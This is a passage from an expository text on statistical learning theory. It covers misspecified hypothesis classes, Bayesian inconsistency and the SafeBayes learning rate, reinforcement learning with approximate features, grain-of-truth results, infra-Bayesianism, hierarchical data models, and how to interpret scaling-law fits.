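apart from logarithms. The proof compares the volume of good settings with the volume of bad ones:

1. Copy the small network into part of the large one, and give the remaining neurons strongly negative offsets so that they always output zero.
2. The weights that lead out of these silent neurons can take any value. With W = 1,000 and w = 10, about 99% of the weights are free. Only about wWD weights and offsets need particular values, and only to a certain precision, so the good settings fill a share of roughly e^(−wWD ln q) of the whole range. Here 1/q is the relative precision, and ln q grows at most in proportion to k, apart from logarithms.
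3. A setting that is wrong on more than a share t of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−tn).
4. Once tn is well above wWD ln q, good settings therefore greatly outweigh the bad ones that still fit.

This is the same argument as for a list of candidates, but with volume replacing the number of candidates. It turns an approximation theorem into a learning guarantee. For example, for a target with Barron norm Q and d inputs, the squared error is of order Q²(W/n)^((d+3)/(2d+3)) if the depth suits the sample size and W exceeds 2d + 3. For 100 inputs, the exponent is about 0.507.

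The target doesn't have to be within reach of a network at every input. Suppose a small network comes within τ/2 of it except on a share ε of inputs. The bound then becomes roughly

Wk(wD/n + ε)

if the large network is wide enough and its weights have a large enough range. Take a target that jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary. A continuous function cannot come within less than 1/2 of it everywhere, but a steep ramp made of two neurons is wrong only on a thin strip. If the strip contains a share 1/n of the inputs, the bound is again of order WD/n. The Barron space excludes such jumps, but here the ramp's large weights matter little, because their size enters Madhow and Wang's bound only through a logarithm.

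Wrong labels weaken the guarantee much more. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound contains a term of order Wε, where W is the width. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, that term is already 1, so the bound is uninformative.

These results are consistent with the lower bounds for samples. Madhow and Wang limit how often the prediction is wrong, and a narrow bump affects too few inputs to change that much. Their theorem also covers the zigzag behind Telgarsky's stripes, because a network of width 2 with one layer per fold computes it. A randomly drawn network that fits the examples would therefore predict the zigzag well from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of folds. But nobody has a feasible way to draw such a network. Trying random settings until one fits could take about e^(wWD ln q) attempts, and gradient descent offers no shortcut for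 the stripes under the conditions of Malach and colleagues' theorem.

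## What goes wrong when the target lies outside the class

A learner cannot reach a target outside its class, however much data it has, but with enough data it can often find the best function inside the class, as with the straight lines fitted to a parabola. But some learners may miss the best function even with plenty of data, and for others a small approximation error may lead to a large loss when the learned function is later used.

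### Convergence to the closest hypothesis

Suppose that each hypothesis is a probability distribution P over outcomes, and that the outcomes really follow P\*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D(P\*‖P) = E[ln P\*(y) − ln P(y)]

is the extra log loss per prediction from using P instead of P\*. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior weight on each hypothesis and multiplies it by the probability which that hypothesis gave to each observed outcome. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under regularity conditions, the resulting posterior weight concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, even if the truth is not among them. Halbert White proved a matching result for maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). He also showed that the usual formulas for the uncertainty of the estimate generally fail in this case, and gave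 a correction.

For example, let the coin be fair, and let the learner consider only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, at even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 4/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2. The expected change in the log odds per toss is

½ ln(4/7) + ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.067

After 100 tosses, the expected log odds favour 0.4 by about 6.7, or roughly 790 to 1. After 1,000 tosses they favour it by 67, so the learner is practically certain of a false hypothesis. This agrees with Berk's theorem, because the divergence is 0.020 for 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7.

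A learner who is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. The coin is fair, so the ticket is worth 50 cents, and further tosses will not correct the learner's mistake.

Early on, the learner may also favour the wrong one of the two hypotheses. In 100 tosses, there is a 14% chance of 56 or more heads, which is enough to tip the odds towards 0.7. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin with the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally far from the truth. Ideally, the posterior should stay near even odds. But 55 heads in 100 tosses already give odds of about a million to one for 0.8, and 45 heads give the same odds for 0.2. A result at least this lopsided occurs about 37% of the time.

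### A good predictor that the posterior misses

Theorems about convergence to the closest hypothesis need stronger conditions when the class is misspecified than when it contains the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show experimentally how much can go wrong in ordinary linear regression.

Their hypotheses model y as a linear function of the first p inputs, for any p from 0 to 50, plus normal noise whose variance is the same for all inputs. The control experiment fits this form, with y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) plus noise of variance 1/40. In the misspecified experiment, a coin is tossed for each example. On heads, all inputs and the output are exactly zero. On tails, the example follows the same formula but with noise of variance 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40.

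The true regression function is in the class in both experiments, so the approximation error under squared loss is zero. The only false assumption is that the noise is constant. The zero examples lie exactly on the true function, so they should do no harm.

Bayesian averaging over the models worked very well in the control experiment, but in the misspecified one it put most of its weight on models with far too many inputs. In the 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen report that the method's average squared error over the first 100 examples was about three times that of the best predictor in the class. The method eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer when they raised the number of available inputs from 50 to 100. The extra inputs made almost no difference in the control experiment.

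A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture of its hypotheses, and a mixture can be closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. With the coin hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, an equal mixture gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. A set of distributions is convex if it contains all mixtures of its members. The set {0.2, 0.8} is not convex, but adding every value in between makes it so. The set of regression hypotheses is not convex either, because a mixture of two normal distributions can have two peaks, or a variance that changes with x.

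In the experiment, the complex models fit some of the noise and therefore underestimate the noise variance. Their functions disagree at most inputs but nearly agree at zero, where half the examples lie, so the mixture is much narrower there than the best single hypothesis. If its standard deviation at zero is half as large, the log loss on each example there falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, which can outweigh worse predictions on the other half of the examples. Barron proved in 1998 that the mixture's average log loss is never much higher than that of the best hypothesis. This bound holds here, but it does not limit the squared error, because low log loss implies low squared error only for single hypotheses.

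Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign if no mixture comes closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis, and bad otherwise. If the class is convex, misspecification is always benign. But making the regression class convex would mean allowing every mixture of normal distributions as the noise, which is impractical.

### Learning more slowly

Their repair raises each probability in the Bayesian update to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the prior weights never change. In linear regression with a standard normal prior, lowering η has the same effect on the fitted coefficients as increasing a penalty on their squares.

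We can see why this works by returning to the coin. Let P̃ be the closest hypothesis, here 0.4, and assign each outcome y under a hypothesis P the weight

P\*(y) × (P(y)/P̃(y))^η

When P = P̃, these weights are the true probabilities. If the weights for every other hypothesis sum to at most 1, the slower update is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating on a class that contains the truth. For the hypothesis 0.7, the sum is ½(7/4)^η + ½(1/2)^η, which is 1.125 at η = 1 and falls to 1 at about η = 0.34. With that learning rate, the odds after 100 tosses are about 10 to 1 instead of 790 to 1. The learner still converges to 0.4, since the slower update only restores convergence to the closest hypothesis.

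In practice P\* is unknown, so the learner has to choose η from the data. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm does this in four steps:

1. Pick a grid of learning rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on.
2. For each rate, compute the posterior from the examples before example i.
3. Draw a single hypothesis from this posterior and find its expected log loss on example i.
4. Add up these losses over all examples and choose the rate with the lowest total.

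Step 3 scores single hypotheses, so it does not select a learning rate η merely because the mixture predicts well. The usual Bayesian way to choose η scores the mixture, and it failed in the experiments. With SafeBayes, the misspecified experiment needed about twice as many examples as the control to reach a given error, as we would expect when half the examples carry little information.

The experiment is strong evidence of a problem at realistic sample sizes, but it does not prove that the learner would fail forever with infinitely many inputs. Grünwald and Langford had proved such a permanent failure, but for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their own design as "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks when the easy examples vary a little. They also cite later work in which SafeBayes clearly outperformed standard Bayesian inference on several real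 data sets. Choosing the number of inputs by cross-validation also had severe problems on these data, so the risk is not limited to Bayesian methods. Grünwald and van Ommen state in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle every kind of misspecification.

### A change in the inputs

Even if a learner finds the best function in its class for the training inputs, that function may be a poor choice for other inputs. Suppose we fit a straight line to the parabola with inputs between −1 and 1, and then use it on inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. The best line for the old inputs is the constant 1/3, and its squared error rises from about 0.089 to about 4.76 on the new ones. The class contains a much better line for the new inputs, with an error of 1/180, but a learner trained only on the old inputs has no reason to choose it.

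If the class contained the parabola, the same change would do no harm, because the parabola is right on both the old and the new inputs. When the class is misspecified, its best function depends on where the inputs fall.

If the input distribution changes but no region of inputs becomes more than C times as probable as before, the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of C. If C is 100, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.1. In the parabola example, no finite C exists because the new inputs lie outside the old range.

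### Small errors in a sequence of decisions

An agent that acts on its predictions changes its own inputs. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes H choices in sequence and tries to maximise its total reward. To do this, it often estimates a value function, the expected future reward of each action in each situation.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that linear functions of d known features come within δ of the value function of every policy, at every input. They prove that when δ is of order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps in a trial, an agent may need a number of trials exponential in H to find a nearly optimal policy, even if actions have no random effects and only the rewards are unknown. If the inputs came from a fixed distribution instead, a number of examples polynomial in d would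 be enough to learn nearly the best linear function.

This can happen in a maze where the agent turns left or right 30 times. One of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) endpoints gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0.

1. Describe each possible turn by a list of 8,400 features, that is, by a vector of length 1. In so many dimensions, we can choose a billion such vectors so that the inner product of any two lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
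2. At each depth of the maze, let v be the vector of the one turn that leads towards the reward. The linear function with weights v gives that turn the value v·v = 1 and every other turn a value between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. The true values under the best policy are 1 and 0, so this linear function is within 0.1 of them everywhere. For other policies we can rescale v.
4. The agent does not know v. Each failed trial rules out only one endpoint, so the agent needs about half a billion trials on average.

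If the features represented the best policy's value function exactly, a polynomial number of trials would be enough for mazes like this one (Wen and Van Roy, 2013). So an error of 0.1, which would be harmless in many regression problems, makes this problem intractable.

Du and colleagues interpret the difficulty as a distribution mismatch. The agent does not know which inputs its value function must be accurate on, and in the maze it almost never encounters the turns that matter most. Many positive results for reinforcement learning therefore also assume that the data cover the situations a good policy would reach.

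Later work measured the amplification more precisely. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) first considers a single choice among many actions, whose rewards lie within ε of a linear function of d features. No algorithm can find an action within order ε of the best without trying nearly all of them, but one algorithm always comes within order ε√d. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) describes the same factor of √d for sequences of decisions when the learner has a simulator. In the maze, ε√d is about 9, more than the whole reward, so this guarantee is useless. To bring ε√d below 0.1, the features would have to represent the values to within about 0.001.

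### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, the learner sees many unlabeled inputs and chooses which ones to have labeled. It can greatly reduce the number of labels it needs by skipping inputs on which all the remaining plausible functions agree. This is risky when the target lies outside the class, because those functions may all be wrong on the skipped inputs, or the learner may already have discarded the best function in the class.

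Yinglun Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, bounds the number of labels a learner needs in this setting. The functions in the class estimate the probability that the label is 1, and at least one of them is within κ of the true probability at every input. The learner may decline to classify an input, which is penalized slightly less than a random guess. To reach an excess error of ε, it needs a number of labels that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), up to factors that depend on the class. But the theorem holds only if κ ≤ ε, because the learned classifier can have an additional error of order κ.

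The condition becomes more important as the required accuracy rises. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound on the number of labels grows by a factor of at most about eight, but the class has to come a hundred times closer to the true probabilities. The approximation error may therefore limit accuracy long before the number of labels does.

Zhu notes that an earlier algorithm works without any such condition but is computationally inefficient. So the condition is a requirement of the known efficient method and may not limit active learning in general.

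### A grain of truth

For a Bayesian learner, requiring the class to contain the target means requiring the prior to give the truth positive weight. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a "grain of truth" in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). They study an endlessly repeated game in which each player chooses a best response given their beliefs about the others' strategies. If each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict the game. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

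The value of even a small weight follows from one line of algebra. If the truth P\* has prior weight w, the mixture Q satisfies Q(y₁, …, yₙ) ≥ w P\*(y₁, …, yₙ) for every sequence of outcomes. Taking logarithms,

−ln Q(y₁, …, yₙ) ≤ −ln P\*(y₁, …, yₙ) + ln(1/w)

The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the truth by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. For w = 1/1000 this is 6.9. The learner who believes in 0.4 loses an extra 0.020 on each toss of the fair coin, so its excess loss reaches 6.9 after about 340 tosses and keeps growing. If the fair coin were added to the hypotheses with a weight of 1/1000, it would overtake 0.4 after about 300 tosses on average. With a continuous range of hypotheses, no single value has positive weight, but positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth usually gives a similar bound that grows slowly with n.

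Solomonoff induction includes every computable target in its hypothesis class, because it gives every program a positive weight. Its only assumption about the target is that some program generates it or the probabilities of its outcomes.

### Learners smaller than their world

Solomonoff induction is not computable, but all its hypotheses are, so none of them describes a world that contains a Solomonoff inductor. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this difficulty is general. A real agent is part of the world it tries to predict and smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. Such a model would also have to include the agent and the model itself.

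Even if a short program generates a very large world, so that a small agent might be able to store the right description, the agent must also compute predictions from it, and the world may depend on those predictions. Consider a machine that reads the agent's forecast for the next bit and outputs whichever bit the agent gave the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The agent gives each bit that the machine outputs a probability of at most 1/2, so its total log loss after n bits is at least n ln 2. If its prior gave the machine a positive weight w, its total loss could never exceed ln(1/w), because the machine's output is fully determined. These bounds contradict each other for large n, so the agent's prior must give the machine no weight, although building the machine takes little more than a copy of the agent.

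The same problem arises in games when each player tries to model the others. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), construct a class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. They use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines which themselves consult the oracle. It can answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. A grain of truth is therefore possible in principle, but no ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly.

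Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed in 2020, weakens the requirement instead. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the truth only has to lie inside one of these sets. Given a hypothesis, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, it might require every second bit to be 0 and allow any behaviour for the others, including that of the machine that contradicts forecasts.

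For the coin, a single hypothesis could replace the two hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7, namely that the probability of heads is somewhere between them. The lowest probability this allows is 0.3 for tails and 0.4 for heads, so the agent pays at most 30 cents for a dollar ticket on tails and at most 40 cents for one on heads. Neither purchase loses money on average with a fair coin, whereas the Bayesian learner paid up to 60 cents for a ticket on tails. But the agent also refuses a ticket on tails at 45 cents, which would have been a good bet.

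Infra-Bayesianism therefore still needs an assumption about the target. The set of all distributions always contains the truth, but the worst case over that set is too bad to give a useful guarantee. A smaller set gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to exclude the truth, so we face the same trade-off as with an ordinary hypothesis class.

### What a false class can still do

If the goal is only to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, misspecification can make learning only slightly harder. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, distinguish the hypothesis class from a larger set of distributions that might generate the data. They define regret as the learner's expected log loss minus that of the best hypothesis in the class, and look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case regret. They prove that this regret is at least what it would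 be if the class contained the truth, and at most about what it would be for a slightly enlarged class. The difficulty of learning therefore depends mainly on the hypothesis class and much less on the larger set.

They computed the regret for predicting one more toss of a coin with n = 1,000:

| Hypotheses for the probability of heads | Possible true probabilities | Worst-case regret, multiplied by 2n |
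|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.9798 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 0.9816 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.0027 |

Allowing the truth to lie anywhere raises the regret by only 0.2%. But regret, like the agnostic guarantee, leaves out the approximation error. If the true probability is 0.9, the closest hypothesis is 0.75, and its log loss per toss is on average 0.072 higher than that of the truth. This is about 150 times the regret in the table.

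The enlarged class can also be much harder to learn than the original, and then the upper bound is uninformative. Vituri and Feder describe a class with one free parameter in which the truth may also have infinitely many other components, each at most half the size of the one before. The total regret grows like log n for the original class but like (log n)² for any slight enlargement.

Their optimal predictor is a mixture that may include distributions outside the hypothesis class, although most of its weight lies on or near the class. This fits the regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, where the Bayesian mixture had a low log loss throughout. That mixture may be enough for someone who needs only good probabilities for the next outcome, but it may not be enough for someone who needs an accurate regression function or wants to know which inputs matter.

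The statistician George Box judged models by whether they were useful for a purpose, remarking that all models are wrong but some are useful. His example was the ideal gas law, which often gives a good approximation even though no real gas obeys it exactly. A false hypothesis about the coin can be useful in the same way. The value 0.4 is good enough to predict that 100 tosses will almost never give more than 80 heads, but not for betting at close to even odds.

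In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that a high posterior probability does not show a model to be true, because the comparison covers only the models that someone has thought of. They instead treat a model as a set of assumptions whose consequences can be checked against the data. After 10,000 tosses of the fair coin, for example, the posterior odds overwhelmingly favour 0.4 over 0.7. But 0.4 implies about 4,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49, and the coin will have landed heads about 5,000 times. Counting the heads therefore shows that 0.4 is false, and the posterior alone could not show this.

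## Testing whether real targets fit the assumption

A thousand noise-free examples can't show whether a target belongs to the Barron space. For any such sample, some two-layer network fits every example, and that network belongs to the space. Adding a narrow spike with vertical sides between two of the inputs gives a function that fits equally well but lies outside the space. By contrast, a hypothesis about a coin implies roughly how many heads to expect, so counting heads can refute it.

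A sample can show that a target's Barron norm exceeds a proposed limit. If two inputs on a line differ by 0.01 and their noise-free outputs by 0.5, the target has a slope of at least 50 somewhere, so its Barron norm is at least 50. A sample can also show that a target lies near Barron space. A trained network with a path norm of 14 is a function of Barron norm at most 14. Under squared loss, its mean squared distance from the target is at most its risk, which we can estimate on held-out data.

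To guarantee a result in advance, we need to know how fast the distance will shrink with larger networks or more data, and such a test does not measure that rate. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples or the size of the network.

### A target known in advance

With an artificial target, we know which spaces it belongs to and can check whether learning goes as predicted. The single ReLU neuron on which E and colleagues compared a network with a kernel method has a Barron norm of 1, but its norm in the kernel's RKHS is infinite. We can see why by spreading the neuron evenly over a small patch of directions that has probability p under the kernel's fixed distribution. The kernel method's outer weight must then be 1/p on the patch and 0 elsewhere, so its mean square is p × 1/p² = 1/p and the RKHS norm is 1/√p. As the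 patch shrinks to one direction, the RKHS norm grows without limit, while the Barron norm stays at or below 1. The kernel method's error bound is proportional to the RKHS norm divided by √n, so with a patch of probability one in a million, the method needs a million times as many examples to get the same bound as for a target of norm 1.

The norms correctly predicted that the network would learn faster, but they did not predict the error exponents. The network's exponent was above 1 for every number of inputs tested. The theorem guarantees only about 1/2 because it also covers the hardest targets of norm 1, which are much harder to learn than a single neuron. The target's norm for the kernel method is infinite, which gives no guaranteed rate, but the method's error still fell. An easy target outside a particular space can also produce a steep learning curve, so a steep curve is weak evidence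 that the target belongs to that space.

### Artificial hierarchies

The most studied test case for compositional targets is the Random Hierarchy Model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simplified picture of language and images. Each class label can be written as any of m groups of s features, each of those features as any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed. No group stands for two different features, so the s^L inputs at the bottom determine the label.

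Take eight classes, eight features per level, and L = 3, s = 2 and m = 8. There are then eight inputs and 16.8 million possible examples. Deep convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of the input, needed about m^L examples per class. In this case that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 in total. Two-layer networks learned only from a sizeable fraction of all possible examples. The number 4,096 comes from comparing a signal with its sampling noise:

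1. Two pairs of inputs that stand for the same feature occur equally often with each label. Pairs that stand for different features usually do not.
2. For a given label, 8³ = 512 sequences of choices determine which of 64 pairs appears in a given position. Each pair gets about eight sequences, and this number varies by about 1/√8, or 35%, from pair to pair.
3. A sample of n examples is spread over 8 labels and 64 pairs, so each combination occurs about n/512 times, with a relative sampling error of 1/√(n/512).
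4. The variation between pairs becomes visible once n/512 reaches 8, which gives n = 4,096.

A network that has learned which pairs are interchangeable can replace each pair with one feature, which halves the number of inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that networks need the same number of training examples to become insensitive to swapping such pairs as they need to learn the task.

They also removed the correlation between groups and labels by choosing rules under which every group is equally common in every class. Parity is the simplest example of such a rule. The target was as compositional as before, but a network of the right depth did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible examples. So for gradient descent to learn a compositional target, the target's parts must also be correlated with the label. The learnable version needs neither smoothness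 nor low-dimensional inputs, though, since changing one input can change the label and every combination of inputs can occur.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that gradient descent can learn the model from about m^L examples if it trains the layers one at a time and the network's layout matches the tree. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) extended the analysis from classification to diffusion models, which generate new data by removing noise step by step, and found that they need about m^(L+1) examples.

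| Task | Learner | Examples needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | two-layer network | a sizeable fraction of all possible examples | experiments with two levels |
| Classification | deep convolutional network | about m^L per class | experiments and the signal-to-noise argument |
| Classification | convolutional network matched to the tree, trained by layer | about m^L | proof |
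| Generation | diffusion model | about m^(L+1) | experiments with two levels |

Features in real data are not equally common. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) therefore gave the k-th most common rule at one level a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), much like word frequencies in a text. In classification, the error then falls as n^(−a/(1+a)), after an initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy. In predicting the next symbol of a sequence, the long-run exponent depends only on the hierarchy. Learning each further level takes m² times as many examples and multiplies the loss by m/v^(s−1), where v is the number of features per level. For s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, the loss falls to a quarter of its value with every 64-fold increase in data, which gives an exponent of 1/3.

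The evidence that real data fit these models is much weaker. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues guessed three levels and an m between 5 and 15. With ten classes, this gives an estimate of 1,250 to 33,750 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But a fourth level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15, and nobody has measured how many levels the images have. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) lists the fixed tree and the random rules among the model's simplifying assumptions.

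### A scaling law as an error split

With natural data we do not know the target, but we can measure how the loss changes with the size of the class and of the sample. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the loss by

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L the loss in nats per token. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, labels the corresponding parts of a closely related law irreducible, approximation and estimation error. The labels are natural. With unlimited data only E + A/N^α remains, which should be the loss of the best model with N parameters. With an unlimited model the remaining excess, B/D^β, should come from the finite sample.

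Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) contains another fit, to 217 of the smaller runs. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, the three sets of constants give:

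| Term | Original fit, 2022 | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Fit to smaller runs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.905 |
| A/N^α (approximation) | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| B/D^β (estimation) | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| Total loss | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

The totals differ by about 5%, but the estimation term differs almost fourfold. In the 2024 fit, E has a standard error of 0.03, more than a third of either of the other two terms. The original constants imply that training makes the best use of computing power at about 70 tokens per parameter, while those of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

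Better fitting does not remove the uncertainty. For each of four published series of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other constants that fit the data at least as well as the standard procedure's. When extrapolated, these fits gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference comes from imperfect optimization, which their algorithm can rule out. But in a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits certified to be within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

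The form of the law is also in doubt. In the additive formula, the estimation term does not depend on model size, whereas a larger class normally has a larger estimation error. *Skaling* (2026) uses a law that couples model size and data instead of adding a separate term for each. On one large collection of runs, this law had less than half the error of the additive one when extrapolated to larger models or to more data. One kind of coupling raises the sum of the two terms to a power. Suppose the excess loss is √(u + v), where u depends on the model and v on the data. If both are 0.01, the excess is 0.141. Unlimited data would reduce it to 0.100, which is the approximation error, so the estimation error is 0.041. For a larger model with u = 0.001, the estimation error rises to 0.073 on the same data. The excess can still be split into approximation and estimation error, but the formula no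 longer gives them as two separate terms.

Training affects both terms, so neither depends only on the class or only on the sample. A/N^α describes the models that training found, which may be worse than the best ones with N parameters. If training goes through the data once, more tokens also mean more training steps, so B/D^β includes some optimization error. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because, for unclear reasons, their losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, note that the fitted law also changes with the range of compute and the set of models.

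### Fitted floors

E, the floor in the fitted power law, is an extrapolation, so it need not equal the Bayes risk. For example, an error that falls as exp(−√(2k)) when the resource is 10^k tends to zero and has no floor. At resources of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the errors are 0.135, 0.086 and 0.059. The power law that passes exactly through these three points has a floor of 0.025, but the true error is already below that at a resource of ten million.

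Ignatov (2026) shows in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* that this is a general problem. He simulated curves whose floor was zero and fitted the same kind of law to them. The fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the lowest observed error, depending only on how gradually the curve flattened. Across 117 published curves, the median fitted floor was 96% of the lowest observed error, which a curve with no floor can also produce. Some of those curves may well have real floors, but the fits do not establish this.

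A fitted scaling law can also put the floor near zero when the true floor is positive. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to models that sort particle jets into 210 classes. The classes overlap, so the Bayes risk is positive, but the best fit puts the floor at practically zero. Other fits of nearly the same quality put it anywhere up to about 0.2.

Even a correctly measured floor depends on the inputs the model receives. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) proves that recoding the inputs reversibly leaves the Bayes risk unchanged, while discarding relevant information raises it. The fitted floors in its image and speech experiments followed this pattern. A floor may therefore reflect a missing input, such as the robot arm's unrecorded joint temperature.

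### Dimension, frequency and hierarchy

Scaling laws could still help to choose a target space if we could infer the kind of target from their exponents. One explanation relates the exponents to the dimension of the data. For targets with s bounded derivatives on a d-dimensional surface, the minimax exponent is 2s/(2s + d). Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 dimensions for ImageNet, a standard image collection. With one bounded derivative, a tenfold cut in squared error would require 10²⁶ times as many examples. An exponent of 0.37, like that for data in the 2024 fit, would require about 14 bounded derivatives. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues add that ordinary kernel methods can also exploit smoothness and low dimension, so this account does not explain why deep networks do better.

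A second explanation, from *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), assumes that a task consists of separate patterns, that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that a model learns the common ones first. A sample of D examples typically contains the patterns up to rank D^(1/(1+a)). The loss is the total frequency of the remaining patterns, which is of order D^(−a/(1+a)). If a model with N parameters can store N^γ patterns, for some γ of at most 1, the corresponding loss is of order N^(−γa).

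This account derives both power laws from one mechanism, but it fits different exponents too easily. The exponents fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues give a = 0.58 and γ = 0.60, and the original ones give a = 0.40 and γ = 0.85. The account allows both pairs, so agreement with either fit doesn't test it unless someone measures a independently. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) goes further by starting from word frequencies, which can be counted, and stating the assumption behind each step to the scaling law. Another weakness of the account is that a model that only stores patterns cannot handle new combinations of them.

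*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding test so far, because it predicts the exponent from two measured properties of a text. The correlation between tokens k places apart falls as k^(−c), and the gap between the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous k, and its limit shrinks as k^(−g). Correlations are detectable in a sample of D tokens only if they exceed about D^(−1/2), so a model can use roughly the last D^(1/(2c)) tokens. Its loss therefore exceeds the limit by an amount of order D^(−g/(2c)).

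| Text | g | c | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions over most of the range tested. The test is not fully independent of the networks, because g comes from the losses of trained models, although different architectures gave consistent values of g. The test also covers only contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those current models use.

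These results favour long-range structure as the explanation for language, at least at this scale, but they do not refute the frequency account in general. In the artificial hierarchies of 2025, rule frequency set the exponent for classification, and the hierarchy set it for next-symbol prediction. Since the right explanation can depend on the task even when the data have the same structure, a power law alone does not identify a target space.

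### A check by varying class and sample separately

Anyone with a real data set can still find out which kind of error is limiting a model. The method is to train several sizes of model on several sizes of sample, and to measure every loss on the same held-out data. The bin example shows what to look for. With the noise variance included, its expected test loss is about 0.25 + 1/(12m²) + m/(4n) for m bins and n examples:

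| Examples | 3 bins | 9 bins | 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2600 | 0.2533 | 0.2576 |
| 10,000 | 0.2593 | 0.2513 | 0.2508 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2593 | 0.2510 | 0.2501 |

With three bins, the loss levels off at 0.2593 however much data we add, but using more bins lowers this limit. With 1,000 examples, going from 9 to 30 bins raises the loss, but with more data the same change lowers it. Even with many bins and many examples, a loss of about 0.25 remains.

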